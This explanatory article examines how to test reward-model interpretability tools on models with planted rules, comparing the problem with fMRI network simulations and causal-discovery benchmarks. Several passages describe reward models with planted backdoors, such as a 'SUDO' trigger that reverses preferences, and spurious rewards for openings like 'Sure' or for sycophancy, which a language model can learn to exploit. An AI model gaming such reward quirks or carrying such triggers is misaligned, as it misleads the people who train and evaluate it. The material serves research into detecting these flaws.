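# Validating Reward Model Interpretability Tools on Models with Planted Decision Rules

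## Reward models, planted rules and what it means to recover one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, usually without a written definition of a good answer, and a separate network called the reward model learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical score. The language model then learns to write answers that score higher. If the reward model assigns higher scores for something irrelevant, such as length or a cheerful opening, the language model can learn to produce it.

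Interpretability tools for reward models are meant to show what a model rewards. Their answers are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary reward model. One way around this is to plant a known decision rule in a reward model and see whether the tool finds it. Few researchers have done this yet, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other language models with planted behaviours.

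### How a reward model learns from pairs

People tend to find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

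The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs the model ranks in the wrong order affect its weights most.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

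The network is usually a language model with a new last layer. It reads the prompt and the response, and its internal state at the final token is a list of numbers, often several thousand. The new linear layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get the score (r = w·h + b, where h is the internal state, w the weights and b the constant). *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model with such a layer, trained for one pass through a set of human preference pairs.

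### Why plant a rule

The preference data show which answer an annotator picked, but not why. The annotator may have picked answer A because it was correct, because it was short or because it began politely. The reward model's output is a single number, so it doesn't give a reason either.

Patterns in a reward model's scores don't reliably show what the model rewards. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of comparing average scores for positive and negative texts to find out whether a reward model responds to positive sentiment. If the negative texts happen to contain more typos, the comparison can show a large effect of sentiment even when the model ignores sentiment completely. The same problem arises with answers that open with "Sure". Refusals rarely open that way, so a reward model that favours compliance will give "Sure" answers higher scores on average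 even if the word itself has no effect.

More careful searches do find real oddities. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a benchmark of reward models, often gives a higher score to a response with extra spaces between the words. On questions about invented events, their search found a preference for short quotations from a named official. When they tested a broader attribute, made-up detail in general, it also raised the score, by about 2.5 points on average. The search's description was therefore true, but it was probably a special case of a wider preference. Without a known answer to compare against, nobody could check how much wider that preference was or what else the search had missed.

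A planted rule seems to supply that answer. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus b to every response that opens with "Sure":

new score = ordinary score + b if the response opens with "Sure", and the ordinary score otherwise.

The example simplifies one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, who used a text pattern to detect "Sure", "Certainly" and similar openings and changed the score by a fixed amount. The size of b is the rule strength. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the bonus multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by e^b, so with b = 1 a response that would have won 40% of the time wins 64%. If both responses open with "Sure", the bonus cancels and the rule doesn't affect the comparison.

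Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs, so adding b to the network's output is enough to test them. White-box tools also use weights, gradients or internal activations, so testing them requires a rule inside the network, which normally means training it in. The result is a planted model. A clean model is prepared in the same way but without the rule, and a tool that reports the rule in the clean model has raised a false alarm.

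Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built the largest set of this kind, although they used language models that answer yes or no rather than reward models. They trained 720 of them to follow small decision trees, because a known tree fixes exactly which inputs matter and at what thresholds. They accept that this makes the setup less realistic, and argue that a tool that struggles in such a favourable setting is unlikely to manage a harder one. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a tool that succeeds on a planted rule will succeed on an ordinary reward model.

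### What the tools do

The two most important families of black-box tool are counterfactual rewriting and hypothesis generation. In counterfactual rewriting, a language model edits a response to add or remove one attribute, and the change in score measures the effect of that attribute. In the running example, the average difference in score between the same answers with and without "Sure" estimates b. Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice, so that side effects such as corrected typos occur in both versions and tend to cancel. Rewriting requires a candidate attribute, which hypothesis generation supplies. In hypothesis generation, a language model reads a batch of responses with their scores and proposes, in words, what the high-scoring responses have in common.

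White-box tools work on the network itself. Attribution divides the score among the input words or the internal components. The logit lens translates an intermediate internal state into the vocabulary words it makes most likely. A reward model has no vocabulary output, so *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) instead projects the state onto the scoring layer's weights to get a provisional score at each layer. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input, such as the same answer without "Sure", and measures how much the score changes.

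A probe is a simple classifier, or a single direction, that separates the activations of responses with an attribute from those without it. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared formatted and plain versions of 500 responses, picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero. This raised accuracy on the hardest part of a reward model benchmark by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

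### Five levels of recovery

"The tool found the rule" can mean at least five things.

| Level | What the tool has to deliver | A pass on the "Sure" model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Evidence of a rule that the clean model lacks | An alarm for the planted model and none for the clean one |
| Name the inputs | The parts of the prompt or response that the rule uses | "The first word of the response" |
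| State the rule | Its condition, direction and size | "Opening with 'Sure' adds about b" |
| Predict new scores | Correct scores or preferences for unseen responses | A rise of b for new answers that open with "Sure", and none when the word comes later |
| Change the effect | An intervention that weakens the rule and spares the rest | The bonus goes and other rankings stay |

A tool can detect a planted rule without revealing what the rule is. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports on reward models with a planted backdoor that reverses their preference when the meaningless word "SUDO" appears in the prompt. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features could separate the reversed pairs from ordinary ones. It needed training examples of both, and it only flags a pair of responses, so somebody still has to work out which word caused the reversal.

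Naming the inputs is much easier than stating the rule. In the models of Zhong and colleagues, a decision tree of depth four uses four of the ten input fields but has fifteen decision points, each with its own setting. On the "Sure" model, an attribution map that highlights the first word shows an investigator where to look, but not whether the model gives the bonus to "Sure" alone, to any agreeable opening or to any one-word opening.

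A rule can also sound right and predict badly. Many graders would accept "The model likes agreeable openings", but this rule implies a bonus for "Of course", which the planted model scores exactly as it did before the rule was planted. Conversely, a second network that copies the scores would predict new ones well without providing a description of the rule.

How well a tool predicts depends heavily on what it is asked to predict. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain the choices of three ordinary reward models. The explainer saw two responses and which had scored higher, then wrote short descriptions of what the reward model favoured. Descriptions from the fully trained versions predicted the reward model's original preference 82 to 92% of the time. In a harder test, another language model added the described behaviour to the losing response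 and removed it from the winning one. Both edits moved the score in the expected direction for only 38 to 48% of the descriptions.

Clumsy edits may have caused some of those failures, and without a planted rule it is hard to say how many. But a hypothetical example shows how the gap can arise. A tool that concludes the "Sure" model rewards willing, direct answers will predict most comparisons correctly, because willing answers often open with "Sure". It will predict wrongly when an editor deletes the word but keeps the answer willing.

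Being able to measure an effect does not guarantee being able to change it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several biases in five reward models and tried to remove each by deleting a direction from the model's internal state. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. It did not reduce sycophancy (agreement with the user for its own sake) or sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models, though both had shown up clearly in the measurements.

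A probe for "Sure" would probably separate the two groups of responses almost perfectly, even in the clean model, because a language model represents the words it reads whether or not they affect the score. Deleting the probe's direction might leave the bonus in place if the word affects the score by another route. Nadaf found a related mismatch in two widely used reward models, where the components that contributed most to the score were not reliably the ones whose replacement changed it most.

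A tool can reach one level without reaching those below it. For example, erasing all information about how a response begins would remove the bonus, but the user might never learn the rule.

### From the intended rule to the verdict

Between the rule that researchers have in mind and the mark that a tool receives lies a chain:

intended rule → training data → learned rule → tool output → grader's verdict

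The test is supposed to measure how well the tool's output matches the learned rule, which is what the model computes after training. However, errors at other steps also affect the score.

Suppose researchers create training pairs by asking a language model to add "Sure" to the start of some answers. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when rewriting text, whatever attribute it was told to change. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to reward clean spelling as well as "Sure". A tool that reported the spelling preference would be correct, but a grader using only the intended rule would mark it wrong.

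A model trained on good data can still learn the wrong rule. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, warn that a language model may produce the planted behaviour whether or not the trigger is present, so they also measure it with the trigger removed. In a reward model, a bonus for every response would cancel out of every comparison, so the more likely error is a rule that is too broad, such as a bonus for all affirmative openings or for "Sure" anywhere in the text.

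Training can also make a rule unnaturally easy to find, which makes the tool look better than it is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same quirks in small language models, and adjusted the training until the quirks appeared at similar rates. The success of white-box tools still varied widely across training methods. A result from a single planted model may therefore depend as much on how the model was trained as on the tool.

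The last step depends on whoever reads the output, so a useful tool can look useless if the reader doesn't make good use of its evidence. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools for examining 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Some tools that produced accurate evidence on their own failed to improve the investigator's results. The investigator used them too little, could not separate the relevant evidence from the noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

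Grading can also be too generous. The investigator in that study submitted ten predictions for each model and succeeded if any one of them matched. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of matching by luck, at least one of the ten would match about 40% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues had an investigator who did not know the quirk write a hypothesis, and a separate judge who knew the quirk grade it. For the logit lens, they skipped the investigator and scored the resulting words against the known quirk. This measures whether the words contain evidence of the quirk, but not whether anyone would have recognised it.

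Errors in training, interpretation and grading can combine to let a tool pass with a description that fits neither the intended rule nor the learned one. Suppose a model was meant to reward the opening "Sure" but learned to reward every agreeable opening. If the tool reports a preference for a polite tone, a lenient grader comparing that report with the intended rule may call it a match.

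## What simulated brain networks showed about fMRI methods

Brain imaging researchers had a similar problem several years before anyone trained reward models for chatbots. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. From these slow signals, researchers try to infer which regions of the brain influence which others. Nobody knows the true network in a living human brain, so a method can produce a plausible but wrong network.

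Researchers therefore simulated brains with networks they had chosen themselves. The network corresponds to the planted rule, and the method used to recover it corresponds to the interpretability tool. Simulation has the advantage that a simulated brain follows exactly the equations its makers wrote, whereas a reward model may learn a different rule from the one intended. So if a method fails to recover the network, the cause lies in the method, the data or the scoring.

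### How NetSim works

The best-known benchmark of this kind is NetSim, which Stephen Smith and colleagues at Oxford published in 2011 in *Network Modelling Methods for FMRI*. It has 28 simulations of networks with 5, 10, 15 or 50 regions, each run for 50 simulated subjects.

Every simulation starts from a list of which regions influence which. *On the pros and cons of using temporal derivatives* (Ochab, Tarnowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a 50-region network, Sim4, with 61 connections between regions. The 50 regions form 2,450 ordered pairs, so 2,389 possible connections are absent.

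An equation then turns the network into neural activity. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* gives it as

dz/dt = σAz + Cu

Here z is the activity of the regions, A contains the strength of each connection, σ sets the speed, and C feeds random on-off inputs u into the regions. Each region also damps its own activity. One region's influence takes about 50 milliseconds to reach another. Smith and colleagues chose a delay near the upper end of the realistic range to give methods that rely on timing their best chance.

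Next, a model of blood flow converts each region's activity into the kind of signal a scanner records. Activity widens the vessels and draws in blood, changing its volume and oxygen content. The speed of this response varies between regions, with a standard deviation of half a second.

The last step imitates the scanner. *Initial validation for the estimation of resting-state fMRI effective connectivity* (Xu, Spreng and Doerschuk, 2016) describes the four most typical simulations. In these, the step adds 1% noise and takes a reading every three seconds for ten minutes, which gives a method 200 readings per region for each subject. Other simulations change the length of the scan, the noise, the way the regions are drawn or the network itself.

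### Connections were easier to find than their direction

Smith and colleagues tested 38 approaches, separately scoring how well each one detected connections and how well it identified their direction. They counted a real connection as detected if the method rated it stronger than 95% of the absent ones. They scored direction as the percentage of real connections whose direction the method identified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

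According to *NetSim*, the FMRIB Analysis Group's public summary of the study, several methods detected connections with high sensitivity when the data were good. These included partial correlation, the related regularised inverse covariance method, and several Bayes net methods, which search for a network that fits all the regions at once.

Partial correlation improves on ordinary correlation because it can separate direct from indirect connections. Suppose region A drives B, B drives C, and each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.6. A and C will then have a correlation of about 0.36, although no connection joins them directly. The partial correlation of A and C, given B, is

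(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

The numerator is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so the false connection disappears.

Correlation and partial correlation are the same for A with B as for B with A, so a method needs some other asymmetry between the two signals to find the direction of a connection. Granger causality uses timing, testing whether adding A's past to B's own past improves the prediction of B. Patel's τ compares how often B is active when A is active with how often A is active when B is active. LiNGAM uses the shape of the signals' distributions, which works only if they aren't Gaussian. Of these, only Patel's τ was reasonably successful, and methods based on timing did very poorly.

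Xu and colleagues later compared several methods on the four typical simulations. Their score is stricter than the original direction score because a method must both find a connection and get its direction right.

| Method | 5 regions | 10 regions | 15 regions | 50 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | 44.0% | 29.5% | 26.2% | 13.0% |
| LiNGAM | 37.2% | 43.5% | 30.1% | 11.9% |
| Patel's measure | 52.8% | 49.1% | 44.6% | 36.6% |
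| Prediction correlation | 53.2% | 50.2% | 45.7% | 40.5% |
| Prediction correlation without the positive constraint | 52.0% | 46.7% | 43.9% | 37.1% |

Prediction correlation, their own method, predicts one region's signal from another's recent past and correlates the prediction with the real signal. Its lead over Patel's measure is small and depends mostly on the main version's assumption that every connection is positive, which is true in these simulations. Without that assumption, it falls behind Patel's measure on three of the four networks.

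Xu and colleagues also gave every method in the table information that a user with a real scan wouldn't have. They used the true network to decide how many connections to keep, and they supplied the fact that connections run in only one direction. The scores are therefore probably higher than the same methods would get without this information.

Longer scans helped considerably. On the 50-region network, Ochab and colleagues found that partial correlation gave its least reliable results with 200 readings and a very good estimate with 1,000. At one reading every three seconds, 200 readings take ten minutes and 1,000 take fifty.

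Drawing the regions wrongly did more damage than any other problem Smith and colleagues introduced. They call the effect "extremely damaging" and advise great caution about results from regions based on an anatomical atlas rather than on brain function.

For example, suppose two unconnected regions have unrelated signals of equal size, and the boundary of the second is drawn so that 20% of its recorded signal comes from the first. The two recordings will have a correlation of about 0.24. No method can determine from the recordings alone that the boundary caused this correlation.

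Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of hemodynamic variability and signal mixing*, reached a similar conclusion with NetSim's generator. They simulated a network of four regions, then reversed one connection or split it in two, and trained a classifier to distinguish the versions using the correlations between regions. The slow blood response alone made the networks only slightly harder to distinguish. They imitated mixed signals by adding background noise weighted toward slow fluctuations, which made the task much harder.

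### The dispute over timing

The poor result for timing methods was controversial because many researchers were using them on real scans. The methods probably failed because a signal in the simulation takes only 0.05 seconds to pass between regions, while the delay in the blood response varies by half a second from region to region. If two regions' blood delays vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds. The region that receives the influence will then show its blood response first in about 47% of pairs, so the order of the blood signals is almost useless for working out which region influences the other.

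Bielczyk and colleagues tested whether the timing of fMRI signals shows which of two regions drives the other. They simulated favourable conditions, with two strongly connected regions, almost no noise and an hour of data, and gave the receiving region 60,000 different blood responses. Differences between the regions' blood responses limited how often the timing indicated the right direction. Taking a reading every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.7 seconds did not help, because more frequent readings only record the misleading order more precisely.

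Defenders of Granger causality argued on theoretical grounds that the blood response should not affect the measure, because it can be treated as a filter and filtering each signal does not change the measure. This argument assumes that the filtered signals are recorded completely, but a scanner takes noisy readings seconds apart.

A more practical approach is to estimate each region's blood response and remove its effect before analyzing the timing. Wu, Liao and colleagues tested this on the 50-region network in *A blind deconvolution approach to recover effective connectivity brain networks* (2012). Sensitivity rose from 20% to 30%, and specificity, the share of absent connections that the method leaves out, rose from 88% to 94%.

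These figures make the improved method look more accurate than it is, because absent connections greatly outnumber real ones. If the percentages cover every ordered pair of regions, the improved method finds about 18 of the 61 real connections and reports about 143 that don't exist. Wu and colleagues say that the improvement doesn't make Granger causality the method of choice for these data.

They also objected to using NetSim as ground truth. Its simulations come from dynamic causal modelling, a framework with its own assumptions about how brain regions interact. The noise is Gaussian, and in the network they analysed, regions do not influence each other in both directions, although real brain regions often do. One of the 28 simulations, Sim13, does add backward connections. Bielczyk and colleagues add that NetSim has very little background activity in the neurons, with a standard deviation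 5% as large as the input.

These are good reasons not to treat a NetSim ranking as a ranking for real brains. But they do little to defend the timing methods, because blood responses also differ between regions in real brains, and more background activity would hardly make the timing easier to read.

### Pooling subjects, and a high score in 2026

Researchers also responded to the disappointing results on direction by giving the methods more data. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011) searched for a single network that would explain many subjects at once. In most of NetSim's conditions, more than 90% of the directions they reported were correct, and they recovered more than 80% of the true ones.

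Most of the gain seems to have come from pooling data across subjects. Xu and colleagues report that on single subjects, the same search did about as well as the best method in the original study, or worse. Pooling suits NetSim because the subjects in a simulation nearly always share the same network and differ only slightly in the strength of its connections. Researchers want to find out how far this is true of real people.

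A method can also do well because it makes the same assumptions as the simulation. *Network discovery with DCM* tested a search based on dynamic causal modelling on data from simulated networks of the same type. The search selected the correct network in all 200 runs, which the paper compares favourably with the results of Smith and colleagues. But the search assumed the same kind of equations that had produced the data, so the perfect score mainly shows that it works when its assumptions are true.

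The same questions apply to a much newer result. In November 2026, Sun, Yang and colleagues reported in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference* an average AUROC of 0.96 across 27 of the NetSim simulations. AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method, NOGI, learns a matrix of connection strengths together with a neural network that predicts how the signals will change. A penalty on the connections removes those that don't help the prediction.

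AUROC alone would not show that NOGI had found the directions of the connections. A method that found all 61 connections in Sim4 but rated both directions of each one equally would still score almost 0.99, because only 61 of the 2,389 absent connections are reversed versions of real ones.

The other reported measure, AUPRC, is more informative here. It is the average share of reported connections that are real, taken as the method reports more of them. The direction-blind method would get about 0.5, while NOGI got 0.79 on Sim4 and 0.90 on average. The two measures can differ widely, as with SCOTCH, an earlier method that got an AUROC of 0.94 on Sim4 but an AUPRC of only 0.34.

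NOGI recovers most directions, which the 2011 methods could not do from one subject's scan. But it fits one network to the combined data of all 50 subjects, which comes to more than eight hours in a typical simulation. The simulated signals therefore contain enough information to recover the network, provided that all subjects have the same one.

The NetSim result is weaker evidence about real brains, because Sun, Yang and colleagues did not test NOGI on real scans and several of its assumptions happen to fit NetSim. NOGI models each region's change as its own dynamics plus a weighted sum of influences from other regions, and NetSim's neural equation has the same form. NOGI can't represent negative connections, and the typical simulations have none between regions. Sun, Yang and colleagues also left out Sim13, the simulation with backward connections, because its network differs between subjects.

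NOGI had its lowest AUPRC, 0.57, on Sim22. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* explains that connection strengths in Sim22 change over time. NOGI assumes they stay fixed.

Unobserved regions could also cause errors in a real scan. In a separate test on simulated neurons, the team hid a random tenth of the cells and ran the experiment three times. NOGI recovered the remaining connections almost perfectly in two runs, with AUPRCs of 0.95 and 0.97, but scored only 0.05 in the third.

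A method can also predict accurately without recovering the correct network. On a simulated network of 100 genes, the forecasting method MTGNN had the lowest typical prediction error of all the methods tested, but it identified the connections no better than chance.

### Checks on real brains

Real scans avoid the assumptions of a simulation, but it is hard to find scans where even part of the correct answer is known. It is easiest to check that a method gives consistent results. Xu and colleagues split 132 people into two equal groups and found that connection strengths in one group predicted those in the other well (r² = 0.87). They also recovered groupings of regions that ordinary correlation had already found. Neither result confirms the direction of a connection, because a method with a consistent bias would make the same mistake in both groups.

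David and colleagues (2008) got better evidence in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* by scanning rats with a form of epilepsy in which seizures start in a known part of the cortex, then recording from electrodes inside the brain to confirm where the activity began. Analysing the timing of the fMRI signals identified the source only after the researchers removed the effects of blood flow.

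This partly supports both sides of the dispute. Differences in blood flow do make timing methods give wrong results in real brains, and correcting for them can work. But a seizure is a strong signal with a clear starting point, so the correction may not work on the ordinary activity of a resting human brain.

Real data can also show how often a method finds something that isn't there. In *Cluster Failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) examined a different type of fMRI analysis, which looks for brain areas that respond to a task. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been performing tasks. The tasks were imaginary, so any response the software reported was a false alarm.

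The fMRI software should have raised a false alarm in 5% of analyses, but across about three million analyses, the rate reached 70% for some combinations of software and settings. These high rates occurred in tests for clusters of neighbouring active points, mainly because the tests' assumption about how similar the noise is at nearby points didn't match real scans. Simulated noise based on the same assumption would not have revealed the error. A permutation test, which estimates chance results by shuffling the real data, generally stayed close to 5%.

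Resting scans contain no task effects, so researchers can't use them to measure how many real effects a method misses. They can measure that in a simulation, but the false alarm rate they get there is only as realistic as the simulated noise. Anyone testing an interpretability tool for reward models has the same reason to use both models with planted rules and ordinary ones.

### Designing a planted-rule test

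NetSim's simulations are easiest to learn from when they change one setting of a standard case, because that change is then the obvious explanation for a drop in the score. A test on reward models could start with a large bonus for answers that open with "Sure". Separate versions could then reduce the bonus, give the tool fewer responses, or add a second rule. If the first version combined all these changes and the tool failed, nobody would know which one caused the failure.

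Evaluators should also score a tool separately on finding which attributes matter and on finding how they matter. A tool might correctly report that the first word affects the reward but wrongly report that "Sure" lowers it. Such a tool could still do well on a combined score, as the direction-blind method did on Sim4, particularly if most of the marks come from rejecting dozens of irrelevant attributes.

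Badly chosen units can distort the results of reward model tools much as badly drawn regions distort fMRI results, since most of these tools depend on someone's choice of units, such as a list of attributes. If the planted rule rewards only "Sure" but the list contains just "agreeable opening", the tool will report a weaker effect of a broader attribute. Users of ordinary reward models don't know the right boundaries, so a test should deliberately include some wrong ones and measure how much worse the results get.

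Assumptions shared by a tool and its test are harder to avoid, because the people who build the tool often choose the rules for testing it. A fixed bonus for "Sure" suits any tool that treats the score as a sum of separate effects. A bonus that applies only when the user has asked for code would be a harder test, and rules chosen by somebody who doesn't know how the tool works would be better still. Even then, the way test data is generated can accidentally reveal the answer. Researchers in causal discovery found that the variance of simulated variables revealed their causal order.

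## How simulated causal graphs gave away their answers

Causal discovery methods try to work out from data which variables cause which. The variables may be brain regions, protein levels, prices or factory measurements. The true causes are rarely known, so researchers test these methods mainly on simulated data, as fMRI researchers did with NetSim. In 2021, three researchers showed that the usual simulations contained a clue to the answer that a method could use without any causal reasoning, and that some of the best-scoring methods probably relied on it.

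### Inferring a graph from data

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows never form a loop, so the variables always have a causal order, in which every cause comes before its effects.

Most simulations use an additive noise model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus random noise of its own:

X_j = f_j(direct causes of X_j) + N_j

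In the linear version, f_j multiplies each cause by a weight and adds up the results. To make a test case, researchers draw a random graph, random weights and random noise levels, then generate perhaps a thousand rows of data. They give the method only the rows, and it has to return the graph.

Data alone often can't show which graph is right. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3, the outer variables are correlated only through the middle one. The reversed chain predicts the same pattern, and so does a graph in which X2 causes both of the others. Graphs that predict the same pattern form an equivalence class. If the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, no method can tell which graph in a class is right without a further assumption, however much data it has.

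Two newer methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM, did surprisingly well on simulated data. They recovered graphs very close to the true ones, including arrow directions, even where the theory guaranteed only the equivalence class.

### Sorting the variables by variance

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found a likely explanation in the variables' variances. In a typical simulation, variance grows along the causal order because each effect includes variation from its causes and adds its own noise.

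Suppose every weight in the chain is 1 and every noise term has a variance of 1. Then X1 = N1, X2 = X1 + N2 and X3 = X2 + N3, and the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives the correct causal order without any causal analysis.

Varsortability measures how often this works. It is the share of cause-effect pairs, direct or indirect, in which the effect has the larger variance, with ties counting as half. (A pair counts more than once if paths of different lengths connect it.) The chain has three pairs (X1 and X2, X2 and X3, X1 and X3), and the effect has the larger variance in all of them, so its varsortability is 1. At 0.5, sorting by variance is no better than guessing.

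An effect doesn't always have more variance than its cause. If X1 had a variance of 1 and X2 were half of X1 plus noise with a variance of 0.5, X2's variance would be only 0.75. But researchers commonly drew weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, and two-thirds of such weights are larger than 1, which is enough to give an effect more variance than its cause unless the two are also connected in some other way. With these settings, varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in linear simulations. It was lower in nonlinear ones, but still averaged at least 0.71 in every type that Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald examined.

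To show how much this clue could reveal, they wrote a deliberately simple method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then predicts each one from all those before it, using a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient becomes an arrow in the graph. On simulated graphs with 50 variables, sortnregress did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM.

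They then standardized the data by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, which changes the units but not the causes. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise had produced excellent results before, but now did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than a random ordering. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved, but it still recovered neither the graph nor its equivalence class. Older methods such as PC, which tests whether variables are independent once others are taken into account, don't depend on units in this way.

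The first two variables of the chain show how NOTEARS can use the clue. It looks for the graph with the smallest total squared prediction error. With the correct arrow, X1 → X2, nothing predicts X1, so its variance of 1 counts as error. X2 adds an error of 1, for a total of 2. With the arrow reversed, the errors are 2 for X2 and 0.5 for X1, a total of 2.5, so NOTEARS chooses the correct arrow. If X1 is a length recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance rises to 100. The correct arrow then has a total error of 101 and the reversed one 52, so NOTEARS chooses the reversed arrow. On standardized data, both arrows have a total error of 1.5.

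Losing the variance order probably doesn't fully explain why NOTEARS's score dropped. The method's error measure suits data in which every variable has equally strong noise, and standardizing the chain changes the noise variances from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) built simulations that kept a varsortability of about 0.99 but had the uneven noise of standardized data. NOTEARS did worse on these than on similar simulations with more even noise. Standardizing therefore removes the variance order and also breaks the method's assumption of equal noise, and the drop in score doesn't separate the two effects.

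### The clues that survive standardization

Standardizing makes all the variances equal, but it doesn't change each variable's R², the share of its variance that the other variables explain. In the chain, R² is 0.50 for X1, 0.75 for X2 and 0.67 for X3. Sorting from lowest to highest R² gives X1, X3, X2, which still puts two of the three pairs in the right order.

X2 comes out too high because it can be predicted from a neighbour on each side, while X3 has only one neighbour. This matters less in longer chains. With ten variables and the same weights and noise, R² rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.94 over the first nine, then drops to 0.90 for the last. Sorting by R² puts 90% of the pairs in the right order. R² rises because each variable inherits more variation than the one before it but adds the same amount of noise, so noise makes up a smaller share of the total.

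In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) used the term R²-sortability for the agreement between this ordering and the causal order. They replaced variance with R² in the simple method and tested it on 1,000 standardized simulations with 20 variables each. In the half where arrows were placed at random, the simple method outperformed PC and matched or beat FGES, another established method, when R²-sortability was close to 1. In the other half, where a few variables had many connections, it beat both at all but the lowest levels of R²-sortability.

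Correlations also reveal the direction of a chain. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 between X1 and X2 but 0.82 between X2 and X3, because links further down the chain contain relatively less noise. Reisach and colleagues (2021) tried a rule that assumes causation runs in the direction in which correlations increase. On standardized data with weights of magnitude 0.5 to 2, the rule was right for 73% of three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains.

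The rule can distinguish a chain from its reverse, even though both belong to the same equivalence class, because it uses how the simulator draws the weights. The theory that rules this out assumes nothing is known about the weights. Ormaniec and colleagues proved a related result for linear graphs with equal noise and at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If every weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, standardized data and the equivalence class together determine the direction of all but at most one arrow in each part of the graph that the class leaves open.

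### Better simulators and new clues

As a remedy, Ormaniec and colleagues also proposed standardizing each variable during the simulation, before it influences the next. In the chain, X2 would start with a variance of 2, and the simulator would rescale X2 to a variance of 1 before using it to generate X3. X3 would then also start with a variance of 2, and both correlations would be 0.71. The R² values would be 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50. Sorting by them gets one pair right, one wrong and one tied, so R²-sortability is exactly 0.5.

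In their experiments, R²-sortability also stayed close to 0.5 for commonly used kinds of random graph. PC did better on the new data than on ordinary standardized data, especially with large graphs. AVICI, a neural network that learns to infer graphs from simulated examples, did worse. The researchers suspect that AVICI had learned from its training data to use the correlation clue. If so, a tool can come to depend on a flaw in the simulations without anyone intending it.

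*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) points out that the new simulator still restricts how large the causal coefficients can be relative to the noise, which may favour some methods for reasons unrelated to any real system. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, add that the simulator makes some real dependencies so weak that methods may miss them. They write that "eliminating one artifact installs another" and suspect that no benchmark can avoid this completely.

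Evidence from the graphs supports their suspicion. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) counted each variable's "relatives", which are normally the variable itself and the variables it is correlated with. Suppose X1 and X2 both cause X3 and have no other connection. X3 is correlated with both causes, but they aren't correlated with each other, so X3 has three relatives and each cause has two.

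An effect never has fewer relatives than its cause, and in many random graphs it usually has more. The pattern is strongest in randomly connected graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, a range that includes many published simulations. Sorting the variables by their number of relatives can then come close to the causal order. Because this number depends on the graph and not on the weights or noise, four procedures designed to control the earlier clues, including Ormaniec and colleagues' simulator, leave it largely unaffected. Sorting this way would not help with the three-variable chain, where every variable is correlated with every other and so has the same number of relatives.

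The choice of graphs can even decide which method wins. Kugler and colleagues compared two methods on simulations with 50 variables and non-Gaussian noise. DirectLiNGAM is designed to find the whole graph from such data. FLOP finds only the graph's equivalence class, so they picked one member of the class at random. FLOP still won on random graphs, because their equivalence classes are usually small and leave few arrow directions to guess. On chains, FLOP found the connections, but the random pick had to get their directions right from 50 possibilities, and DirectLiNGAM won. Someone who saw only the results on random graphs would conclude that FLOP is better at finding directions.

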